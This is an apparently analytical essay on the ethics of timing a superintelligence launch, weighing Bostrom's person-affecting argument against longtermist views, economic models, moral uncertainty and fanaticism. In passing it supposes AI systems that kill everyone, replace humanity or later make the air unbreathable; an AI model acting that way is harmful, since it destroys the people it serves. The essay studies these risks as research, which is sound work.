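An 85-year-old with heart failure may have only a year or two left, and has little to lose from an early launch of superintelligence. A healthy 20-year-old could wait for thirty years of safety research and probably still be alive to benefit. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, and anyone who accepts one would then have a reason to launch earlier than the averages suggest.

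But it isn't obvious who is worst off, since an 85-year-old has already had far more life than a child who will die at ten. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer than that adds little. The young then have the most to lose, so the best launch date is significantly later.

He rejects this view because he thinks people object to the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure, rather than to long life itself. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that very old people value their time highly even in poor health, but it is weaker evidence about whether a thousandth year of life matters as much as an eightieth.

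The argument also assumes that poor people would get the new medicine soon. From the day of the launch, they would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, but they might wait decades for an expensive treatment.

### What does a year's delay cost?

The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites add up to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths. Someone who counts only present people should then accept a year's delay only if the delay lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.76 percentage points.

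A delay can be worthwhile with a little less risk reduction if the launch itself is dangerous, because a failed launch saves nobody. If the launch has a 50% chance of failure, a year's delay loses about 31 million lives in expectation, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.38 percentage points.

Bostrom's timing model greatly overstates the deaths from a short delay. It assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives people an average of 40 years left. With today's population, that means 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people who die in a given year are old, and most of the population can wait a few years with little risk of dying.

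Using the real death rate instead of the model's higher one can change the recommendation. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. The first year of delay then lowers the risk by one percentage point. At the model's death rate, the deaths during that year are as bad as about two points of extinction risk, so developers should launch at once. At the real death rate, they are as bad as about 0.6 points, so developers should wait. Even someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has reason to be more patient than the model implies, at least when the delay is short. The difference shrinks for a delay of several decades, because many of today's young people would be old by then.

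In online debates about slowing AI, people sometimes say that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. If each of the next ten years of delay would lower the risk by 0.9 points, someone who followed this rule would reject all ten and accept nine points of avoidable risk.

One critic objected that a society which kept accepting a 1% risk of extinction to save a year would probably destroy itself within a century. The chance of surviving a hundred such gambles is indeed only 37%. But people who want long lives for the present generation would have no similar reason to gamble again once they had safe superintelligence and the medicine that comes with it. The objection is stronger against a general policy of accepting a 1% risk of extinction whenever the benefits look large enough.

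The 1% rule can also justify a good deal of caution. Another participant in these debates thought that a delay of about ten years would satisfy it, especially if developers used weaker AI systems under human control to reduce deaths in the meantime. That participant gave only about a 7% chance that the world would do even as much to reduce the risk as the rule calls for.

Counting only people alive today becomes awkward when a delay lasts ten years. More than a billion children would be born in that time, and a failed launch would then kill them too, but the count leaves them out. Including them means counting some future people, though perhaps only those who will be alive when the disaster happens.

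On the total view, a year's delay is much easier to justify. If 62 million people each lose 1,400 years, they lose 87 billion life-years in total. On Bostrom's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering extinction risk by one in nine million would make up for that.

A longtermist has more reason to worry that something else will destroy civilisation during the delay. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom describes, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage fall in AI risk is no higher than the yearly risk from everything else. A simple version of the comparison uses Ord's estimates, which imply about a one in fifteen chance of existential catastrophe this century from causes other than AI, or 0.07% a year. If superintelligence would remove those other dangers, a longtermist should wait as long as each year of delay lowers AI risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

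Both views therefore favor waiting if another year would lower the risk by a full percentage point, and launching if it would lower the risk by only a hundredth of a point. They disagree in between. Suppose the risk is 10% and each year of delay cuts it by 5% of its current level, so the first year removes half a percentage point. Someone who counts only present people should launch at once, while a longtermist should wait nearly forty years, until the risk is about 1.4%. By then, around half the people alive today would be dead.

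### Do people only want longer lives?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says that Bostrom's paper came as a shock because Bostrom is known for warning about existential risk. He accepts that Bostrom states his assumptions openly, but thinks this makes it too easy to disown the conclusions. He argues that researchers are responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to leave for later, especially if a disaster might happen before the other half of the analysis appears.

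In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only existing people matter. He had planned to cover future generations too, but left them out because the paper was already long, and he said he might never write that part. He thinks it is useful to work out what one moral view implies before combining it with others. He added that his earlier papers focused mostly on the perspective of all possible people, which is even further from how governments behave. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future.

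That last point is true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. One critic made this objection by imagining that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. The critic thought almost any politician would call that a catastrophe. The scenario is close to the comfortable case. The surveys described earlier support the critic, since most people consider even a painless extinction bad.

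People alive now may also want things that a count of their own healthy years leaves out. They may hope that their children will have children, or that their country and its language will survive. Bostrom does consider that grandparents might want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people might want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only relationships between people who already exist, so it leaves out his own concern for future generations.

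Even a modest concern for future people makes a large difference to timing. In the basic timing model, the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. The best plan for present people is to wait nine years, which gives them an average of about 770 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait 22 years, which would cut the risk from 32% to 16%.

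Another reader objected that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest very long lives, because both have the same effect on average life expectancy. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. But it would leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble is worse.

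Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it as a level of risk people ought to accept. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. These replies are reasonable, but they also mean that a longer average life isn't enough to justify a launch, and most of the paper's tables are about how to make the average life longer or better.

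Häggström notes that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately even when the risk of extinction is 95%. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research achieves almost nothing, lowering the risk each year by less than about 0.06% of its current level. His wider complaint doesn't depend on this example. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to a thousand, most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%.

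For this reason, he thinks the decision requires informed consent. He considers unanimous consent too strict because it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to approve. The comparison with surgery strengthens his point, because a heart patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life, while a dying person who chose superintelligence would also be choosing it for healthy children. A vote wouldn't remove this conflict, because a majority that decided to wait would also be deciding for people who would die before superintelligence arrived.

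### How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop, given that it could bring faster growth or extinction. In his simple model, a planner chooses how many years to use AI (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023). Each year of use makes people richer and adds to the chance that everyone dies. The planner tries to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by how well off the survivors are.

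Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Over forty years, AI use would produce about a 50-fold rise in income and a one in three chance of catastrophe. The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short summary of the research, reports that people might accept that trade.

A worked example shows where such a result can come from. Suppose that life at today's income is worth 6 units, and that each time income multiplies by about 2.7, life becomes one unit better. After T years of AI use, expected welfare is

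e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

where the first part is the chance of survival. This is highest at T = 40, when people are about 55 times richer and there is a 33% chance that everyone is dead. Yet expected welfare has risen only from 6 to 6.7. The planner accepts an enormous danger for a fairly small improvement.

The result also depends heavily on how much becoming very rich improves people's lives. If no amount of money could raise the value of life above 7 units, and most of the improvement came from the first increases in income, the planner would stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of just over 4%. Few people think a 55-fold rise in income would keep improving their lives as the first version assumes, so 4% may be closer to the risk people would accept for money alone.

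According to Bostrom's summary of the research, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk from AI if it also reduces mortality. A billionaire gains little from another million dollars, but may value another ten years of life as much as anyone else does. Like Bostrom's own argument, the economic case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on cheaper goods.

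Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* for effective altruists by adding the option of pausing to make AI safer. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had missed some of the best solutions, and pausing was worthwhile in cases where the original results had not shown it. Small errors and assumptions can change these models' results, which is a good reason not to use them to set a launch date.

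### Could present people have a stake in the far future?

Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that people who might live for a very long time have a personal interest in the far future. If so, someone could care about the next thousand years without giving any weight to people who don't yet exist.

Under Bostrom's assumptions of a 1,400-year life expectancy and a constant yearly risk of death, about 93% of a person's expected remaining years would fall more than a century from now. Even a 4% chance of such a life would put more than half of a person's expected remaining years beyond the next hundred.

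People with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would also need civilisation to survive. An extinction risk of one in six per century after the launch would cut their life expectancy to about 390 years. They would have strong personal reasons to prevent engineered pandemics in the 2300s, or to make sure that an AI system that serves people well today doesn't make the air unbreathable in 150 years, when about nine in ten of them would still be alive.

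The prospect of a thousand-year life brings concern for present people and concern for the long future closer together on what to do after a launch, but not on when to launch. People must survive until such a life is available, so the prospect gives those who are old or ill even more reason to hurry. Present people's own stake in the future also ends eventually. After 10,000 years, fewer than one in a thousand of them would be alive, while a longtermist would still care about the next billion years.

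### Who wants to slow down, and for whose sake?

Some of the best-known calls to stop AI development rest mainly on what it would do to people alive now. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban with no fixed end date, although according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. If the chance of extinction were 99%, not launching would be the better choice even in Bostrom's simplest model. Their disagreement with him is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and a person could agree with them without counting future generations.

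AI developers tend to present AI's benefits alongside its dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei discussed misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs. In an earlier essay, he had imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Häggström praised him for speaking openly about the risks, but objected that he still treated pushing ahead as the only option. He also thought Amodei had dismissed arguments for expecting catastrophe by appealing to his experience of building AI, without explaining what that experience had taught him.

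People who agree that AI should slow down may still want different kinds of pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer gives up part of its lead to make a finished system safer. Such a pause would end when competitors caught up, so it is unlikely to stop superintelligence for good. But it would probably be short, because the leading companies are only months apart.

A government could impose a longer pause, though an exemption for national security might move the most dangerous work into secret military projects. An international ban could prevent this if inspectors were able to enforce it. But it would also be the hardest pause to end, and Bostrom fears that it could become permanent or require worldwide controls that turned into a tyranny. Someone who is seriously ill has reason to fear any long pause. A longtermist can accept decades of delay, but has at least as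 much reason as the ill person to fear a permanent ban or a lasting tyranny, because either could deprive humanity of most of its future.

A person can also want a delay for more than one reason. Häggström cares about future generations and objects to leaving them out. He also says he is 58 and worries about AI killing him before he is 65.

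## How can someone who is unsure between these views weigh them?

Many people find something right in both ways of counting, because they feel that a long and happy future would be worth having but also that nobody is harmed by never being born. Consider a donor who is 50% confident in the total view and 50% confident in a view that counts only existing people. She can fund one of two projects from the earlier examples. The training project, which teaches AI systems never to kill people, has a 1% chance of turning the violent case into the comfortable case. The repair project has a one-in-a-million chance of fixing the flaw that would end humanity in 150 years.

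The training project is worth 3.3 billion life-years on either view, because both count existing people. The repair project is worth nothing if only existing people count, but 750 billion life-years on the total view, using Bostrom's low figure for future lives.

She could treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather, multiplying each project's value on each view by her credence in that view and adding up the results. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, defend this rule where such sums are possible. She finds the two views equally plausible, so the training project scores 3.3 billion and the repair project 375 billion. The training project would come out ahead only if her credence in the total view fell below half of one per cent, so under this rule she acts almost as if she were certain of that view.

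Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this happens whenever enough future people are at stake. They imagine a policy that reduces the lifetime welfare of everyone alive by 0.1% and lowers the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, the policy saves 700 million future lives in expectation, while the welfare lost equals that of seven million lives. Someone should therefore support the policy even if their credence in the total view is only about 1% of their credence in the view that counts existing people.

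In this example, extinction means only that no generation follows the present one, so it resembles the comfortable case. If extinction would also kill everyone alive, the policy would save up to 70,000 existing people in expectation, but existing people would still lose far more from the policy than they would gain.

The total view wins so easily because the stakes on its rival are limited to what the eight billion people alive today can gain. Some other views have no such limit. On Roberts's restricted neutrality, miserable future lives make the world worse and happy ones don't make up for them. Suppose a fifth of future lives would be miserable, each as bad as a happy life is good. Someone torn between her view and the total view would then need more than 25% credence in the total view for survival to come out better than extinction. Greaves and Ord make a related point about views on which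 an extra life improves the world only if it is better than some minimum level. If that level is high and future lives are mediocre, including these views can make a large future come out worse overall.

### Putting two theories on one scale

The donor's sum assumes that a life-year is worth the same on both views. This seems natural, because the views differ only in who counts besides existing people. But someone might hold that the claims of existing people are much weightier than anything that matters on the total view, and neither view rules this out.

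Other pairs of theories have even less in common. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with the average view, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. One population has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, and another has 16 people with an average of 25. The larger population has 200 more units of total welfare, but its average is 25 units lower. For someone with 50% credence in each view, the larger population seems better. But if we multiplied every number on the average view by a million, that view would still rank populations the same way, and the smaller population would have the higher combined sum. Some philosophers conclude that comparing amounts of value between theories is meaningless, and if they are right, the donor can't use the rule at all.

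She could instead give the theories equal influence by rescaling them so that the gap in value between the best and worst options is the same on each. The training and repair projects would then tie, and a slight change in her credences would break the tie.

Oddly, this method lets an option the donor would never choose change the result. Suppose she remembers that she could also fund something terrible, which would cost existing people 3.3 billion life-years. Adding it to the list doubles the gap between best and worst on the view that counts only existing people, so the difference between her two original options now counts for half as much on that view. The gap hardly changes on the total view, so the tie is broken in favour of the repair project.

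Some versions avoid this by rescaling over all possible options, but it is hard to say what those options are. Greaves and Ord think that under equal-say methods it is an open question whether the total view would dominate real decisions about extinction.

### Bargaining between theories

The donor might follow the theory she finds most plausible. Her credence is evenly split, so this gives no answer, and in other cases the answer depends on how she divides up the theories. If she distinguished two versions of the total view and gave 25% credence to each, the view that counts only existing people would become her favourite, although she hadn't changed her mind.

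In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) raise a similar objection to following a favourite theory. They develop an alternative, first suggested by Bostrom, in which a person imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour a voting system in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so that a narrow majority can't get its way every time.

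The donor's parliament has equal numbers of delegates for each view. If the two groups refuse to cooperate, each project has a 50% chance of winning. But suppose there is also a joint project that would do 70% as much for existing people as the training project and 70% as much for the long future as the repair project. Both groups should prefer it to a coin toss. The table compares the options in life-years, assuming that half the money achieves half as much.

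| Use of the money | Counting only existing people | Total view | Average at 50% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training project | 3.3 billion | 3.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Repair project | 0 | 750 billion | 375 billion |
| Half to each | 1.65 billion | 377 billion | 189 billion |
| Joint project | 2.3 billion | 527 billion | 265 billion |

Maximising expected value favours the repair project, while the parliament would probably agree on the joint one.

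Bargaining can also help with choices that can't be divided like money. In the earlier case, superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a twentieth each year. Delegates for existing people want to launch at once, while delegates for the total view want to wait nearly forty years. The donor would also wait that long if she maximised expected value across both views.

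If the parliament tossed a coin between these dates, the average risk of extinction would be 5.7%. About 30% of people alive today would die, on average, either while waiting or in a failed launch. A guaranteed wait of twelve years would lower these figures to about 5.4% and 14%, so both groups should accept it. (This is a rough illustration and ignores dangers from causes other than AI.)

The method doesn't settle which voting system the delegates should use. Voting theorists have proved that every system has at least one serious defect, and the donor could get different advice from different systems. The method also doesn't settle which decisions the delegates should consider together. This matters because if they voted on the AI launch and a health budget at the same time, they could trade support on one for support on the other.

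### Splitting the budget

A simpler solution is to divide the money in proportion to one's credence in each view. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already use something like this to distribute billions of dollars, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supports it. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, set aside money for several worldviews, which differed about uncertain facts as well as ethics. It called this "worldview diversification".

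The donor would give half her money to each project. This guarantees something for existing people, however large the future might be. On the total view, the split is a very large loss, because she gives up about 373 billion life-years to gain 1.65 billion. A strict split could also leave the joint project unfunded if each half went to the project that one view favours most. If an unusually good chance to help existing people came up one year, the donor might help them more by borrowing the other half and repaying it later, but allowing such loans is already a form of bargaining.

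### How quickly do our effects fade?

The repair project might not really have a one in a million chance of saving the long future. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody who thought carefully about consequences would rely on a forecast beyond a few centuries. Later research somewhat supports his caution, finding that experts often do little better than chance at predicting politics and economics, and that their accuracy falls as they look further ahead.

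Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the future's importance grows faster than our ability to predict it shrinks. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on improving humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for those thousand years, they could raise that chance by at least one percentage point. The money would buy about two trillionths of their labour, so he assumes it would raise the chance by one in fifty trillion (2 × 10⁻¹⁴).

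Even if this succeeds, the benefit may not last. A later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway. Or another civilisation might have replaced humanity if it had died out, in which case saving it made less difference than it seemed. Tarsney uses r for the combined yearly rate of such events. If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys six billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit is roughly

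(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion)/r

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about one in 80 million a year. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might be higher than that by itself.

The result changes if people settle other stars. In his main version, settlement starts in a thousand years, spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and eventually reaches 300 million people per star. The table shows the expected years of healthy life from the same $1 million.

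| Yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in a million | 120 | 470 billion |

With space settlement, preventing extinction beats public health if r is below about one in 7,400 a year. Ord's estimate of existential risk this century works out to about one in 550 a year. If the risk never fell below that rate, public health would win in both versions.

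Tarsney deliberately chose figures unfavorable to longtermism. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and future people on Earth had a hundred times the total welfare of people today, r could be as high as 0.6% a year.

He also argues against relying on a single guess for r. If there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, given that it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million, that is enough to make preventing extinction at least 47 times better than public health in expectation. Longtermism survives the challenge, but most of its advantage may come from a very unlikely scenario.

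### Is preventing extinction an exception?

Many attempts to change the distant future could easily have no lasting effect. A later government can repeal a good law, or might have passed it anyway if today's government hadn't. But humanity can't return from extinction, and if it survives, it may last for a very long time. Tarsney therefore expects work on existential risk to have more lasting effects than attempts to improve institutions or values.

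Critics can reply that preventing a catastrophe may only postpone extinction. If the danger stays high, as in Thorstad's argument about future hazards, the people saved will soon face another catastrophe. Saving humanity would then resemble changing the violent case into the comfortable case.

AI raises a further problem. In Tarsney's main example, the aim is for an intelligent civilisation to exist in the part of the universe we can reach. An engineered virus that killed everyone would probably prevent this, but AI systems that replaced humanity, as in Barnett's argument, might not. To show that preventing an AI takeover matters for the long run, a longtermist therefore has to predict that a future guided by humans would be better than one guided by AI. That is much harder than predicting that humanity wouldn't recover from extinction, and more like predicting the effects of changing a society's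 values.

### What if we don't know which way the effects go?

Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for deep uncertainty about whether an action will do more good or harm in the long run. In a 2016 paper, Greaves distinguished an easy kind from a difficult one. Helping someone across the road is an example of the easy kind. It slightly changes the timing of their day, which may affect when they conceive a child and so who is alive centuries from now. But you have no reason to expect these changes to be good rather than bad, so you can reasonably ignore them.

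The choice is difficult when we have reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger. AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI more useful to companies and bring dangerous systems sooner. Malaria nets save children, which affects population, economic growth and politics in ways that could help or harm later generations. Mogensen argues that if we admit how little we know about such effects, we may be unable to say which of two charities does more good overall, even when one seems obviously better.

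Suppose the donor decides that the repair project could raise or lower humanity's chance of survival by up to one in a million. On the total view, its value lies somewhere between a loss and a gain of 750 billion life-years, and she can't say where. Halving this range to reflect her 50% credence in that view still doesn't settle which project is better, because the possible loss or gain remains far larger than the 3.3 billion life-years that the training project offers.

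A parliament would work better. Delegates for the total view wouldn't know what to vote for, so they could let the other delegates choose the training project in return for support on an issue they did understand. Splitting her budget would also let her spend half of it on helping existing people while she tried to learn more about the future.

### Should tiny chances of enormous value decide?

Philosophers call a moral view fanatical if a tiny chance of enough value always outweighs a guaranteed benefit. In Pascal's mugging, an example Greaves and Ord discuss, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any amount of happiness in return. You don't believe him, but unless you are certain he is lying, he can promise enough happiness to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

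Greaves and Ord reply that preventing extinction is more like insuring a house, which people sensibly do even when the chance of a fire is well under 1%. They also think nobody should give the total view much less than 1% credence, given how many philosophers accept it and how many problems its rivals have.

This shows that the donor's confidence in the total view isn't absurdly small, but her project's chance of making a difference might be. Tarsney suggests testing a decision by ignoring the very best and very worst possibilities and seeing whether the recommendation changes. On pessimistic assumptions, preventing extinction might lose its advantage if she ignored possibilities with a combined chance of about one in a billion billion. On optimistic assumptions, that combined chance might have to be one in 100 million or more.

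Another worry is that evidence stops making much difference. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that doubts about AI risk may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes. They could do so for someone who counts only existing people. If a new argument made AI safety seem a hundred times less effective than in the earlier $125-a-life example, malaria nets would become the better buy. But on Bostrom's low figure, AI safety would still save future lives at about one cent each, so a longtermist could accept the new argument completely without changing where they give.

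One of the two main replies to the charge of fanaticism is that small chances add up. A million votes often decide an election, even though a single vote almost never does. Similarly, Tarsney's $1 million has a tiny chance of saving humanity, but if everyone refused to contribute for that reason, the chance of saving humanity might fall by a full percentage point. This reply works well when the chance is small only because each person contributes a small share of a large effort. It doesn't help if success would matter enormously only in some very unlikely kind of future, because a thousand more donations wouldn't make that future more likely.

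The other reply is that avoiding fanaticism has strange consequences too. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain. You would probably accept a 99% chance of saving a million instead, and then a 98% chance of saving a billion. If you keep accepting a 1% smaller chance of a vastly larger benefit, after about 1,400 steps you will have exchanged a certain rescue for a one in a million chance. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse a slightly smaller chance, however much larger the benefit. Philosophers, including Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, have studied this dilemma, and every way of resolving it has implications that are hard to accept.

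Fanaticism doesn't always favour longtermism, either. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who maximised expected value across theories might have to spend their life avoiding insects, even if they thought this theory was almost certainly false. A parliament limits the problem, because a theory with a one in a million chance of being true gets only one delegate in a million, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

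### Is the best option always a duty?

So far the donor has been comparing how good her options are. But people aren't always required to do what is best, and some ways of bringing about good results are wrong. Greaves and Ord restrict their argument to value for this reason. The total view is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, and someone can accept it while believing that rights limit how we may pursue the better ones.

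Greaves and MacAskill offer an argument to get from value to duty:

1. When a great deal is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the cost to the person choosing is comparatively small, they ought to choose one of the near-best options.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. In those decisions, the near-best options are also near-best for the far future.
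4. So in those decisions, people ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future.

The first step is plausible in ordinary emergencies. You may be free to spend a Saturday as you like, but not if giving it up would save a thousand lives. The donor also seems to fit the argument well. She has already decided to give the money away, so supporting the repair project costs her nothing extra and doesn't violate anyone's rights.

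But the conclusion is less secure if the beneficiaries may never exist. Saving a thousand people is urgent partly because each of them has a claim to be helped. If people who never exist have no such claims, as contractualists think, the number of possible future lives can't create a duty in the same way. The donor's $1 million could save about 180 people with malaria nets, and each of them could object to being left to die for a one-in-a-million chance.

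Special obligations limit the argument too. Most people think parents should spend money on their sick child even when it would do more good elsewhere. Governments also have special duties to their own citizens. A longtermist can accept these duties and still think that concern for the far future should guide how any remaining money and effort is used. But a health minister who neglected today's patients to help people a million years from now would be failing at the job she had accepted.

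There are also limits on how much anyone has to give up. Greaves and MacAskill's conditions allow for this by covering only cases where the sacrifice is comparatively small. But almost any sacrifice looks small beside the whole future. If "comparatively" means compared with what is at stake, a person might have to give up their health, home and children's education to lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. A defender of limits has to say that some sacrifices are too large to demand, whatever the benefit.

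Constraints matter most when someone could protect the future by harming people now. Suppose that killing 1% of everyone alive would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If the 82 million victims each had 40 years left, they would lose about 3.3 billion life-years. On the total view, the reduction in risk would be worth about 230 times as much. Almost everyone would still think the killing monstrous. Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't support it, because it would violate a very serious constraint. Someone can accept the total view and still refuse, as long as they believe that people have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others.

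The difference between value and duty also changes what a longtermist can say about the two extinctions. Killing someone with 40 years left to live prevents fewer years of life than a couple's decision not to have a child who would have lived happily to 75. A supporter of the total view may therefore have to say that the childless outcome is worse in one respect, but no sensible person concludes that the couple did something worse than murder.

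The same holds for the whole species. If an AI company gave people everything they wanted and, as a result, fewer and fewer chose to have children until humanity died out, the total loss might be almost as great as if the company's systems had killed everyone. But killing everyone would also violate the rights of eight billion people. A longtermist can therefore think the two extinctions nearly equally bad as outcomes and still believe that causing the violent one would be incomparably worse.
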